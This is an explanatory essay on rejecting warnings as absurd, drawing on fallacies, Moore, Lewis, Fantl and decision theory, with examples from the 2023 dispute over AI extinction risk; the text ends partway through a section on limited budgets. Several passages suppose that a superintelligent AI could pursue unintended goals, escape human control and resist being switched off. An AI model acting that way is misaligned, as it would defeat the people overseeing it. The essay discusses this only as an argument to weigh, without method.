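# Dismissing a risk as absurd, and the role of ridicule in debates about new technology

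## What does it mean to dismiss a risk as absurd?

Dismissing a risk as absurd means rejecting a warning because the harm sounds impossible or laughable, without addressing the reasons given for the warning. People have long replied this way in disputes about unfamiliar technology and in philosophy. Logicians treat several of these replies as informal fallacies, which are errors in an argument's content rather than its logical form. There is some justification for the habit, though, since many outlandish claims are false and nobody has time to refute them all. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, bears on when people may disbelieve what they cannot refute. Decision theory bears on when a remote danger deserves attention, and experimental psychology on how laughter affects an audience. Many recent examples come from the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI)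 could cause human extinction.

Dismissing a claim means rejecting it without addressing the argument for it, whereas engaging with it means responding to that argument's premises or reasoning. A dismissal can be polite, and a rude reply that identifies a false premise still counts as engagement.

### Four responses to a warning

People who do not accept a warning can respond in at least four ways, and writers use the word "absurd" for all of them.

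Someone who rejects a risk may judge the argument for it weak, which takes a specific objection, such as that a premise is false or a step does not follow. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has laid out a basic argument for existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). MIT Technology Review's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* condenses it to three premises: humans could build a superintelligent machine, one that can outsmart every other intelligence; they could be unable to control it; and it could do things they do not want. The conclusion is that humans could build a machine that wipes them out and that nobody could stop. The condensed argument has a gap, because things that are possible separately may not be possible together, just as a tossed coin can land heads or tails but not both.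 A defender can close the gap by adding that all three premises could hold of the same machine, which most readers would probably grant. The objection is small, but it identifies a specific flaw, and justifying it only requires being right about that flaw. It does not show that the conclusion is false, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

Another response is to reject the conclusion while admitting that one has found no flaw in the argument. In 1763 James Boswell and Samuel Johnson discussed George Berkeley's doctrine that matter does not exist. Boswell said they were both satisfied that it was false, but that nobody could refute it. Such a rejection is justified if independent evidence against the conclusion is strong enough to make a hidden mistake in the argument more likely than the conclusion itself. For example, a bank manager who reads a forecast in which a corner bakery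 becomes larger than the national economy within ten years knows that the spreadsheet contains an error before finding it.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dismisses people who warn of AI catastrophe in half a sentence: "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". It then discusses why they make such warnings. The commentary does offer some independent evidence, a list of predicted catastrophes that never arrived, including the population bomb and peak oil. A record of past warnings can count against a new one, but a list that contains only the failures cannot show how often such warnings fail.

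A person can decline to examine an argument without having an opinion on whether its conclusion is true. The choice is about time, and justifying it means comparing how long the examination would take and what it might reveal with what else could be done in those hours. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017) gives an example of a bad choice. Donald believes that poor Americans are simply lazy. When he sees an article arguing that lack of opportunity contributes to poverty, he rejects the idea as silly and scrolls past without weighing its merits. The essay defines closed-mindedness, roughly, as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and dogmatism as the narrower fault of refusing to engage with relevant alternatives to a belief one already holds. The options include sources as well as ideas, so a person who will not listen to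 the poor about poverty is also closed-minded.

That definition depends on the word "relevant". Ignoring a pamphlet on numerology doesn't make someone closed-minded, and the hard cases are those where people disagree about whether a warning is more like the pamphlet or the article. A busy reader who skips the article may keep his existing beliefs, but skipping it gives him no new reason to hold them.

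Ridicule presents a claim or its holder to an audience as an object of laughter or contempt. Unlike disbelief, it requires an audience. It need not make a claim, since repeating an opponent's view in an incredulous voice is often enough to suggest that the view doesn't deserve a reply. Ridicule is an act, so whether it is justified depends on how it affects the audience and the target, and on whether the target deserves it. In the early eighteenth century, the third Earl of Shaftesbury thought that ridicule could help to test opinions. Some jokes do contain an argument, and a listener can judge that argument like any other.

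### Three remarks from June 2023

A single reply may combine several of these responses. Shortly before the three remarks below, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIT Technology Review quoted the three sceptics in quick succession, which makes them sound as if they share one opinion.

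Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the statement. Reports differ on what LeCun called "preposterously ridiculous". According to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, it was the concept of AI as a grave threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review reports that it was "doomerism". Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* applies the phrase most narrowly, to the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control.

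In its narrow version, LeCun's remark insulted Vold's argument but also engaged with it, because loss of control is one of the argument's premises and LeCun gave reasons for rejecting it. He said that the machine would run in a data centre with an off switch, that people who realised it was unsafe would not build it, and that the fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines. In a later interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he added that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, and gave orangutans as an example of clever animals with no such wish. These reasons are open to doubt. The off switch is an answer only if the machine cannot keep people from using it, and the advice not to build an unsafe system works only if somebody recognises the danger beforehand. LeCun also compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets, which engineers achieved over decades, and TIME's editors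 inserted a note that the trial and error behind safe flying had killed thousands of passengers. Still, a critic can argue with each of these points. Someone who met only the two-word verdict would have seen a dismissal, and the verdict is what gets repeated. A year later, TechSpot opened its report of another LeCun interview with the phrase "complete B.S."

*Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, telling the Financial Times that spending "all of our time" debating extinction by a superintelligent machine is "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He was calling the debate absurd because of the time and attention it takes up, so the remark is a case of declining to examine the risk. But he was recommending that choice to the whole public, which takes more justification than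 making it for oneself. In support, he warned that bot farms could flood social media with accounts that nobody can tell from human ones, and that patients might trust chatbots for medical advice. Those are reasons to focus on other problems if attention is scarce and the extinction risk is tiny. Mollman reports that Gomez did consider a takeover exceptionally improbable, so his judgement about how to spend time depends on a judgement about the risk itself. Because he objected only to spending "all of our time" on extinction, even someone who wanted a tenth of the public debate to concern it could agree with his statement.

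Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose existential risks. She was judging the argument for the risk. If she was right, the argument was unsupported, but the risk could still be real. Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that one would expect to see the evidence if the claim were true. Vold, who takes the other side, concedes much of Whittaker's point. She writes that such catastrophes are unprecedented, so arguments about them "must be theoretical in nature". The two seem to disagree less about what anyone had observed than about whether a theoretical argument can support a warning at all. Whittaker was also describing the evidence as she saw it in June 2023, so quoting her can't settle the question for any later year. In the same article she talks of ghost stories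 and "religious fervor", which may be ridicule or a serious account of why people believe in the danger. Neither helps to decide whether the evidence exists.

### Denying the event and denying its probability

The Center for AI Safety's statement refers to a "risk of extinction" from AI but doesn't predict that extinction will happen. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told MIT Technology Review that his group chose those words because "existential risk" means different things to different people. Many people who issue warnings likewise claim only that there is a chance of disaster. The reply "AI will not wipe us out" contradicts someone who is certain that it will, but not someone who puts the chance at five per cent, because that person also expects that it won't happen.

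The warning is that the event has a probability of 0.05. This is compatible with the event never happening, so a critic who disagrees with the warning has to dispute the probability. To illustrate with invented numbers for Vold's premises, suppose that the chance of anyone building a superintelligent machine is 0.5, the chance of losing control of it if it is built is 0.4, and the chance of its then destroying humanity is 0.25. The product is 0.05. A critic who thinks the true figure is 0.001 has to lower one or more of these numbers enough to make the product fifty times smaller, for instance by cutting the last from 0.25 to 0.005. A critic who only calls the story absurd has not said which number is wrong. LeCun's remark about off switches does bear on the second number, and his remark about orangutans on the third, whether or not they are convincing.

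The difference also affects what we can learn if E does not happen. The warner thought that outcome 95 per cent likely and the critic thought it 99.9 per cent likely, so it is only slight evidence for the critic. Five independent warnings, each giving a five per cent chance, would all come to nothing about 77 per cent of the time. The CSIS commentary's list of predicted catastrophes that never happened is therefore strong evidence against people who said disaster was certain, but only weak evidence against people who gave it a small chance. A much longer list would be stronger evidence against the second group, because a hundred such warnings would all come to nothing less than one per cent of the time if the stated chances were right.

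Another way to deny a stated probability is to say that nobody is in a position to state one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) does this when it calls the extinction thesis a speculative hypothesis "rather than a demonstrated probability". That may be a fair objection to a precise figure, but it doesn't support a figure of zero, which nobody has demonstrated either.

Pollsters and headline writers blur the same distinction. Taylor reports a survey of 119 chief executives at an invitation-only Yale meeting in June 2023, in which 42 per cent said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58 per cent said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The reported results have no category for executives who thought it could happen but probably would not. The headline also described the belief that AI had this potential as a fear.

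### Reductio, ridicule and the stone

"Absurd" has a respectable use in logic. Reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction or a known falsehood from it, in steps that anyone can check. Nicholas Rescher's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with division by zero. If x is not 0 and x ÷ 0 is some definite quantity Q, then x = 0 × Q. But zero times anything is zero, so x = 0, which contradicts the starting point. Therefore x ÷ 0 cannot be a definite quantity.

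Rescher distinguishes three forms of reduction to absurdity, according to whether the reasoning ends in a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or merely something implausible or anomalous. One of his examples of the last and loosest form is "If that is true, then pigs can fly," which is phrased as an inference although its second half doesn't follow from its first. ICAR's *Absurd*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, adds a reduction "to the undesirable" and allows the method to test proposals as well as assertions. Warnings tend to combine an assertion that there is a danger with a proposal for dealing with it. An undesirable consequence is a good reason against the proposal but no reason to doubt the assertion. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and Gomez criticised it as "not plausibly implementable". If he was right,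 the pause was a bad plan, but his objection had no bearing on the size of the danger.

An appeal to ridicule makes a claim look laughable and treats that as proof that the claim is false. For example, someone says that the continents once formed a single landmass, and another person replies that a giant must have cut it up with a saw. The original claim is true and did not involve a giant. In a milder example, people mocked LeCun's ideas about artificial neural networks for decades before those ideas became a foundation of current AI, according to TIME. One such case shows that people can be wrong to laugh at an idea, but not how often they are. Someone who merely thinks "this sounds absurd, so it is probably false" is using a rule of thumb called the absurdity heuristic, and need not believe that sounding absurd proves anything.

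The appeal to the stone declares a claim absurd or false without giving a reason. Its name comes from the conversation at Harwich, where Boswell said that nobody could refute Berkeley. Johnson kicked a large stone so hard that he rebounded from it and said, "I refute it thus." Berkeley had never denied that people who kick stones feel resistance. He held that the resistance, like the stone, consists of ideas in a mind, and anyone who held that view would still expect a sore foot. Johnson has his defenders, and Boswell took the kick as an appeal to first principles, which one has to accept before any argument can begin. On that reading, Johnson was reporting where his own doubts stopped. He may have been right to stop there, but the kick would not have shown a follower of Berkeley where the reasoning failed.

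Boswell's position in this scene raises the question of what a person may privately disbelieve without being able to say what is wrong with the argument for it. Johnson's raises a second question, about what counts as an answer when someone has given reasons for a warning and other people are listening.

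## May one reject an argument without finding its flaw?

There are arguments that nearly everyone rejects before finding the mistake. Suppose that a pupil meets this proof. Let a and b both equal 1. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, so 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 1 = 0. The pupil may check every line and find nothing wrong, but she would be foolish to become less sure that 1 and 0 are different numbers. She knows that the conclusion is false, so she knows that some step is bad before she knows which one. (The bad step is the cancelling, which divides both sides by a − b, and a − b is zero.)

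Boswell rejected Berkeley's doctrine as false while saying that nobody could refute it. Few people would object if a pupil rejected an argument that contradicted arithmetic without finding its flaw. Philosophers disagree about which beliefs outside arithmetic are secure enough to justify rejecting an argument this way, and a person who dismisses a warning without offering an objection needs at least one such belief.

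### Moore's reply to the sceptic

G. E. Moore, who taught philosophy at Cambridge in the first half of the twentieth century, reasoned like the pupil when he argued against sceptics, who hold that nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind. One sceptical argument has two premises: to know that you have a hand, you must be able to rule out that you are dreaming, and you cannot rule that out. The conclusion is that you do not know that you have a hand. The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. One can therefore reject the conclusion, but only by rejecting at least one premise. Moore was more certain that he knew he had a hand than he was of any philosopher's premise about dreams, so he concluded that at least one of the premises was false.

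This is a better reply than Johnson's kick, because Moore gave a reason for thinking that the argument failed. A sceptic can still object that Moore only reported how confident he was, when the dispute was about how confident he was entitled to be. William Lycan records a protest of this kind from a sceptic who complains that his opponents have ruled him out by fiat. The sceptic asks why his own hypothesis isn't also innocent until proven guilty, if the beliefs of common sense are.

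The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly defended Moore in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005), arguing partly that when a general principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, one should keep the judgement and give up the principle. Philosophers often work this way. Many defined knowledge as justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck. Most readers judged that those people did not know, and gave up the definition. The sceptic's premise about dreams is also a general principle, and it conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, "I know that I have a hand".

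Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails, although, as the title suggests, Pickavance does not expect sceptics to win often. Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, rejects both Kelly's preference for particular cases and the idea that common-sense beliefs are always more plausible than philosophical claims. She starts from the accepted fact that science has overturned some common-sense beliefs, such as the belief that two events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all. But scientific arguments also rely on philosophical assumptions, such as which theory to prefer when two fit the data. If a scientific argument can defeat a common-sense belief, those assumptions must be more credible than the belief. A purely philosophical argument with equally credible premises could then defeat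 it too.

Hardly anyone in this dispute doubts that Moore had hands. Rinard's point is about where such a belief gets its authority. Absolute simultaneity seemed obvious to people who had never dealt with anything moving at close to the speed of light and had no evidence about what happens at such speeds. Moore had much better grounds for believing in his hands, since he had used them every day of his life. So a critic who says that a warning conflicts with common sense also needs reason to think that common sense is reliable on that subject.

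### Lewis and the incredulous stare

The philosopher David Lewis held a view that other philosophers found very hard to believe. According to his modal realism, whatever might have happened does happen in some other world. For example, there might have been purple penguins, so some world contains them. These worlds are as real as ours, with their own space, time and inhabitants, but nobody can travel or send a signal between them.

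Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, says that modal realism met with "incredulous stares" when Lewis first endorsed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes the stare as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, offered without a substantive counterargument. Lewis would say, "I do not know how to refute an incredulous stare."

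Lewis could not ignore the objection from common sense, because he respected common sense himself. Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* quotes his 1973 remark that it isn't the business of philosophy to undermine or justify people's existing opinions "to any great extent". In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis therefore tried to reduce the conflict between his theory and common sense. He suggested that when people say there are no purple penguins, they mean there are no actual ones, and by "actual" they mean "in this world". Lewis agreed that there are none of those. The University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month July 2018* describes this as a strategy to reduce the objection from common sense to an incredulous stare.

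Lewis granted that some disagreement remained. deRosset (2011) explains that Lewis, in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, treated it as a drawback to be weighed against what the theory could do. A philosopher who accepts the other worlds can define possibility and necessity in terms of what exists in them, and no longer has to take those notions as basic. Lewis thought this benefit outweighed the drawback, but nearly all of his readers thought it did not. deRosset quotes Ted Sider, a sympathiser, as saying of the theory that "almost no one other than Lewis accepts it in its entirety".

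Lewis seems to have treated the stare correctly. Widespread disbelief counted against his theory even while nobody could say what was wrong with it, but enough evidence on the other side could in principle have outweighed it. The stare also gave him very little to respond to. By the early 1980s, Bricker reports, philosophers had backed it with arguments and had proposed other accounts of possible worlds, for instance as abstract objects, and Lewis wrote his book in reply to them. The people who stared may have been entitled to their disbelief from the start, but the subject advanced when some of them explained it. They could safely wait, since nothing in another world can affect this one, but people who stare at a warning may not have ten years to find their objection.

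### Fantl on knowing that an argument misleads

Moore defended beliefs that almost nobody disputes. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, claims the same right for disputed beliefs, including those about vaccines, global warming and the existence of God. He calls a person closed-minded towards an argument if she would refuse to lower her confidence in her belief even after spending significant time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to expose a flaw. He argues that people often ought to be closed-minded in this sense.

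Fantl (2024) sets out the reasoning in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*. A person can know that a controversial claim is true even when she can find no flaw in an argument against it. Someone who knows a fact should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason for doing. For example, someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it. Similarly, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it. So someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy can infer that any argument that he was acting under orders is misleading. She should stay as confident as she was, whether or not she can answer the argument.

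This is close to the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke devised and Gilbert Harman discussed in his book *Thought* (1973). Suppose Ada knows that her train leaves at eleven. Any timetable that gives a different time must then be misleading, and she should disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading. So, it seems, she should disregard every such timetable, and nobody who knows something ever needs to look at evidence against it. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Ada knows when the train leaves before she looks at the timetable, but after she reads that it leaves at half past ten, she may no longer know this. In that case she doesn't know that the timetable is misleading either, so she isn't justified in ignoring it.

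Fantl accepts the conclusion that Harman wanted to avoid, but only in some cases. He agrees that a convincing counterargument sometimes destroys knowledge but denies that it always does, and the example of 1 = 0 shows that he is right to deny this. He and Harman therefore disagree less than it seems, mostly about how often knowledge survives such an argument.

### Why an amateur might be safer than an expert

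Fantl's answer depends on how surprising it would be to find no flaw. Gregory Stoutenburg's review of Fantl's book illustrates this with a coin. Two heads in a row are hardly evidence that a coin is biased, because a fair coin often lands that way. Similarly, an amateur who finds no flaw in a technical argument has learned little about whether it is sound, because he would probably miss a flaw even if there were one.

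Suppose that an amateur finds no flaw in 95 of every 100 sound statistical arguments and in 90 of every 100 misleading ones. He is only about 1.06 times as likely to find no flaw in a sound argument as in a misleading one (a likelihood ratio of 95/90), so finding none should barely change his opinion. A statistician who finds no flaw in 95 of the sound arguments but only 5 of the misleading ones has a ratio of 19, and she should take her failure to find a flaw seriously. Fantl applies this to psychic phenomena, which some people defend with statistical summaries of many controlled experiments. A reader who knows no statistics may be unable to answer them, but Fantl argues that he can still know that there are no psychic powers if his belief rests on grounds he understands better than the statistics.

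So ignorance can protect a belief that expertise would endanger. Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, objected that this should trouble an amateur who thinks about it, since an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, and it seems the amateur should do the same. Fantl replies that the amateur can just as well suppose that an expert would find the mistake. He concedes that this changes if the amateur learns that an expert has looked and found nothing, because this new evidence may destroy his knowledge. Similarly, a layman who reads an alarming argument about technology can assume that some specialist would see through it, but not once he learns that competent specialists have examined it and still take it seriously.

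Ballantyne also objected to Fantl's view that people can sometimes know a claim is true or false just because it feels obviously so. He argued that amateurs have not seen a representative sample of the evidence in a field, so their sense of what is obvious there is untrained. Fantl answers that people need no expertise in ethics to know that certain acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople also have other sources of knowledge, which is how they know, for example, that chlorophyll makes plants green. The chlorophyll example supports the claim that amateurs can have knowledge more than the claim that a feeling of obviousness can be enough for it. Most people know about chlorophyll because biologists agree about it and told them, and laypeople can get this kind of knowledge only where experts have settled the matter.

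Stoutenburg writes that if people know as many controversial things as Fantl thinks, closed-mindedness about them follows fairly easily. A reader who finds that result implausible should question whether people know those things at all. The choice is then between dogmatism and scepticism about ordinary controversial beliefs. It may be less stark than it sounds, since a person can be 90 per cent confident of something and act on it without claiming to know it, but that person can no longer use Fantl's reason for disregarding counterarguments.

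### Thinking you know

People who are wrong often feel that they know. Fantl admits that he says little in his book about when a person does know, and that someone who mistakenly thinks she knows could use his principle to ignore arguments she ought to hear. He replies that anyone can misapply a true conditional statement. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" remains true even though people who wrongly think a gun is empty sometimes kill someone.

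The reply is logically correct, but gun safety instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded because people misjudge whether a gun is empty and the mistake can be fatal. A general policy of hearing out arguments that one feels sure are wrong has the same justification. It wastes some time when the feeling is right, but it also catches some errors. Fantl begins his book with a passage in which Bertrand Russell grants that the open mind has theoretical limitations but says that in practice he would almost always advocate it.

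Heather Battaly, the philosopher who wrote the Cardiff University essay on closed-mindedness, has defended a similar exception. She treats closed-mindedness as usually a vice, but has argued that it can be a virtue for someone who has knowledge and lives among people who spread falsehoods. This exception also requires knowledge, and an example in her essay shows why a person might be wrong about having it. A man's indoctrination has left him unable to notice that poor people work hard. He is willing to consider the evidence but never sees any. In her view he is closed-minded, perhaps through no fault of his own, and he would not learn this from his own experience.

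Someone entitled to keep a belief must still decide how to treat a person who challenges it. Fantl thinks that people who know an argument is misleading should often not discuss it, because pretending to have an open mind would be deceptive and admitting to a closed one would probably persuade nobody. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts that one need not be open to claims one knows to be false, but she defends talking to the people who make them. Her example is a friend who loses his job, spends months at home on social media and begins to repeat the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory. She would start by trying to understand what drew him to it. She compares this to talking with a heroin user, where one can express concern without pretending that one might be persuaded to use heroin.

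Fantl agrees that this can work, but he thinks it takes unusual charm. The friend wants a point-by-point reply, and he would be less willing to talk if he knew that the other person did not intend to learn from him. Hiding that is therefore worse than ordinary tact, and Fantl compares it to an estate agent failing to mention that the sellers are avowed Nazis. He and McCormick disagree mainly about how hard it is to be tactful without deceiving anyone. Neither recommends contempt as a way of changing the friend's mind, and McCormick expects it to do worse than trying to understand him.

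### Epistemic learned helplessness

A person can also reject an argument without claiming to know anything about its conclusion. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes how he did this with ancient history. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he found them devastating. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

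He escaped by reading other cranks, several of whom were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Stories of Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of the arguments that had convinced him must have been wrong, and he concluded that he was "just gullible in the field of ancient history". He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore arguments against it, however good they sounded.

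Alexander had found higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is on a question. He had learned that he could not use his feeling of conviction to tell true theories from false ones, though he had learned nothing new about the ancient Near East itself. He calls his response "the correct Bayesian action", meaning that it follows the rules of probability. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a convincing argument should not change one's opinion.

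Alexander then goes a little further than this reasoning allows when he says he will refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right. If he thought a theory had a 3 per cent chance of being true before he heard the argument, he should still think so afterwards, rather than lower the chance to zero. The reasoning does not favour sceptics in particular, because someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in some field should also give no weight to an ingenious argument that a danger there is unreal.

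Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks most people are right to apply it more widely, because otherwise a fluent politician or salesman could talk them into anything. But he admits that if everyone did so, society would lose the people who take strange arguments seriously. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also "the only people who can figure out if something basic and unquestionable is wrong".

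How well the policy works depends on what a person relies on instead of the argument. Alexander could rely on archaeologists, who had spent their careers on the evidence and broadly agreed with one another. Without such a group, he would have had only his first impression of each theory, and his experience with Velikovsky had just shown him how unreliable those impressions were.

### What rejection costs

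None of these writers thinks a person can accept every premise of a valid argument and still reject the conclusion. Somebody who rejects the conclusion has to doubt the premises too, and probability theory sets a minimum for that doubt. The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams, who developed a logic for premises that are only probable, showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

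If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That second probability is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of each premise being false, because adding them counts any overlap more than once.

Take a warning with four premises:

1. Somebody will build a machine that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
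2. If somebody builds it, it will act on goals that its makers did not intend.
3. If it acts on such goals, nobody will be able to stop it.
4. If nobody can stop it, the result will be a catastrophe.

Suppose a valid argument has four premises and concludes that there will be a catastrophe. If a critic gives each premise a probability of 90 per cent, each has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false is at most 40 per cent. The conclusion can be false only if a premise is false, so the critic must give the catastrophe a probability of at least 60 per cent, however absurd it sounds and whether or not the premises are independent.

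Suppose the critic gives the catastrophe a probability of 1 per cent. Its uncertainty is then 0.99, so the uncertainties of the four premises must add up to at least 0.99, or about a quarter each on average. The critic can divide this doubt among the premises in any way, for instance by giving each a probability of 75 per cent, or by accepting three completely and giving the fourth a probability of 1 per cent.

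To reject the conclusion, the critic must doubt at least one of the four steps by about a quarter, and may well have to doubt it by more. Suppose the critic thinks of each figure as the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The probability that all four happen is then the product of the four figures. At 90 per cent each, the product is about 66 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent with equal figures, the critic would have to put each step at about 32 per cent, and so doubt each by 68 per cent.

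The rule is compatible with what Moore did. It allows a person to start by rejecting the conclusion and then lower their confidence in the premises to fit, without saying which premise is false. If the pupil is certain that 1 is not 0, her doubts about the steps of the proof must add up to at least 1, but she can spread them across the steps until she finds the faulty one. She cannot remain 99 per cent sure of each of the half-dozen steps. So when Fantl speaks of finding every step compelling, he can only mean that each step seems right. A person who rejects the conclusion must believe some of the steps less firmly than they seem to deserve.

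Two things reduce how much a critic must doubt each premise in order to reject the conclusion. The first is doubt about whether the argument is valid. Most arguments in ordinary language leave gaps, as the condensed version of Vold's argument did, and a critic can treat "these premises really do lead to that conclusion" as a further uncertain premise. With five premises in all, the average doubt needed falls to about a fifth. The second is the argument's length. Ten premises at 90 per cent each have uncertainties that add up to 1, so the rule sets no minimum probability for the conclusion. Anyone who already finds the premises of a warning about as likely as not can dismiss its conclusion without doubting them any further.

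The rule is therefore most awkward for a critic who says, "I can't fault any of your premises, but the conclusion is ridiculous." The remark is coherent, because someone can fail to find a fault in a premise and still not believe it. But if the critic hardly doubts any of the four premises, his position is inconsistent, and he has to either doubt the premises more or take the conclusion more seriously.

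### Knowledge about machines that do not exist

Moore and Fantl both start from cases in which someone knows that an argument's conclusion is false. It's harder to say how anyone could know that a forecast about an unbuilt technology is false.

A law of nature can justify rejecting an argument without finding its flaw. If an inventor presents drawings of a machine that runs for ever without fuel while driving a mill, an engineer can reject it without finding the fault in the drawings, because the conservation of energy has far more support than any claim the inventor could make about gears. The engineer could reject a warning about such a machine for the same reason. The bank manager can similarly reject the forecast about the bakery, because a corner bakery cannot sell more than the whole economy produces. These rejections are as well justified as Moore's appeal to his hand, but they cover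 only forecasts that conflict with something already established. No comparable law rules out a machine more intelligent than people.

Expert testimony can supply it too, as it does for chlorophyll, but only if the experts broadly agree. LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio in 2023 about the danger of extinction from AI, so a layman could not learn from those three whether there was one. He would need some other reason to think one of them was right.

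The feeling that the danger is obviously unreal is a weaker reason to reject the argument. Fantl suggests that a sense of obviousness may provide knowledge because it draws on a lifetime of experience. That may be true of psychic powers, since people have had every opportunity to meet a mind reader and have not found one. But nobody has spent a lifetime among machines more intelligent than people. The feeling would probably be just as strong if the danger were real, in which case it is not evidence either way. Past false alarms about other technologies are better evidence, and they can make a new warning improbable. How improbable depends on how similar the cases are and how often such warnings have come true.

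A claim can be improbable without being known to be false, and Fantl's own reasoning shows why the difference matters. He holds that someone who knows a fact should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. If a householder knew that her house would not burn down this year, she would have a decisive reason to cancel her fire insurance. She should not cancel it, so by Fantl's principle she does not know this, even though the house almost certainly won't burn down. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, but would not abandon every precaution against it, does not know that it won't happen. He therefore cannot disregard an argument for the danger on the ground that he knows it is misleading.

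When a warning claims only a chance of disaster, a critic would need to know that the chance is negligible to reject the argument without finding its flaw. Conservation of energy can support the claim that a perpetual motion machine has a negligible chance of working. For most unbuilt technologies, both the critic and the person giving the warning have only estimates, so neither is entitled to assume in advance that the other's arguments are misleading.

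Alexander's policy carries over more easily, because it doesn't require knowledge. A reader who has found that he is easily persuaded by speculation about future machines can reasonably keep his earlier estimate after hearing a frightening argument he can't answer. But the policy doesn't determine what that estimate should be, and a low estimate still leaves some danger. If he puts it at one in a thousand, he has to decide whether that is enough to justify the time needed to examine the argument properly.

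## When is an improbable risk worth the cost of examining it?

A doctor who is nearly sure that a lump is harmless may still order a biopsy, because the test is cheap and a missed cancer may be fatal. Likewise, people can decide to examine a warning without believing it. An examination is useful only if it could change what somebody does. It is worth doing when the chance of such a change, multiplied by the loss that the change would prevent, exceeds the cost of the examination.

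Suppose an engineer tells a town council that the dam above the town has a hidden crack and will burst in the next big flood. (The figures here are invented.) The council thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is right. A survey would cost £20,000 and would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the crack if it exists. A repair would cost £5 million and prevent £100 million of damage, a net saving of £95 million. The chance that the survey leads to a needed repair is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0008, so the expected saving is 0.0008 × £95 million, or £76,000. If the survey also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a crack in a sound dam, the cost of needless repairs lowers the expected saving by about £5,000, to £71,000. This is more than the £20,000 cost of the survey, so the council should pay for it even though it is 99.9 per cent sure that the engineer is wrong.

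With these figures, the survey is not worthwhile if the chance of a crack is below about 1 in 3,000. It would also be worthless if the council could not afford the repair, however likely the crack was, because the result would not change what the council did.

People often don't reason this way about danger. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. They may also treat a risk as nonexistent when it is far from trivial. In his example, someone would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, and the same amount to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance, ignoring a hundredfold difference in risk. Someone who calls a 1 in 1,000 danger absurd and treats it as zero also ignores probability, but underreacts instead of overreacting.

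### Ten thousand letters

Now suppose that 10,000 engineers write to the council, each about a different dam, and that the same figures apply to every letter. Each survey still passes the test on its own, but together they would cost £200 million, and the council has £200,000, which is enough for ten. If it chose ten letters at random, it would find 0.008 cracks on average, so it would almost certainly find nothing. Each survey now uses money that the council could have spent on another.

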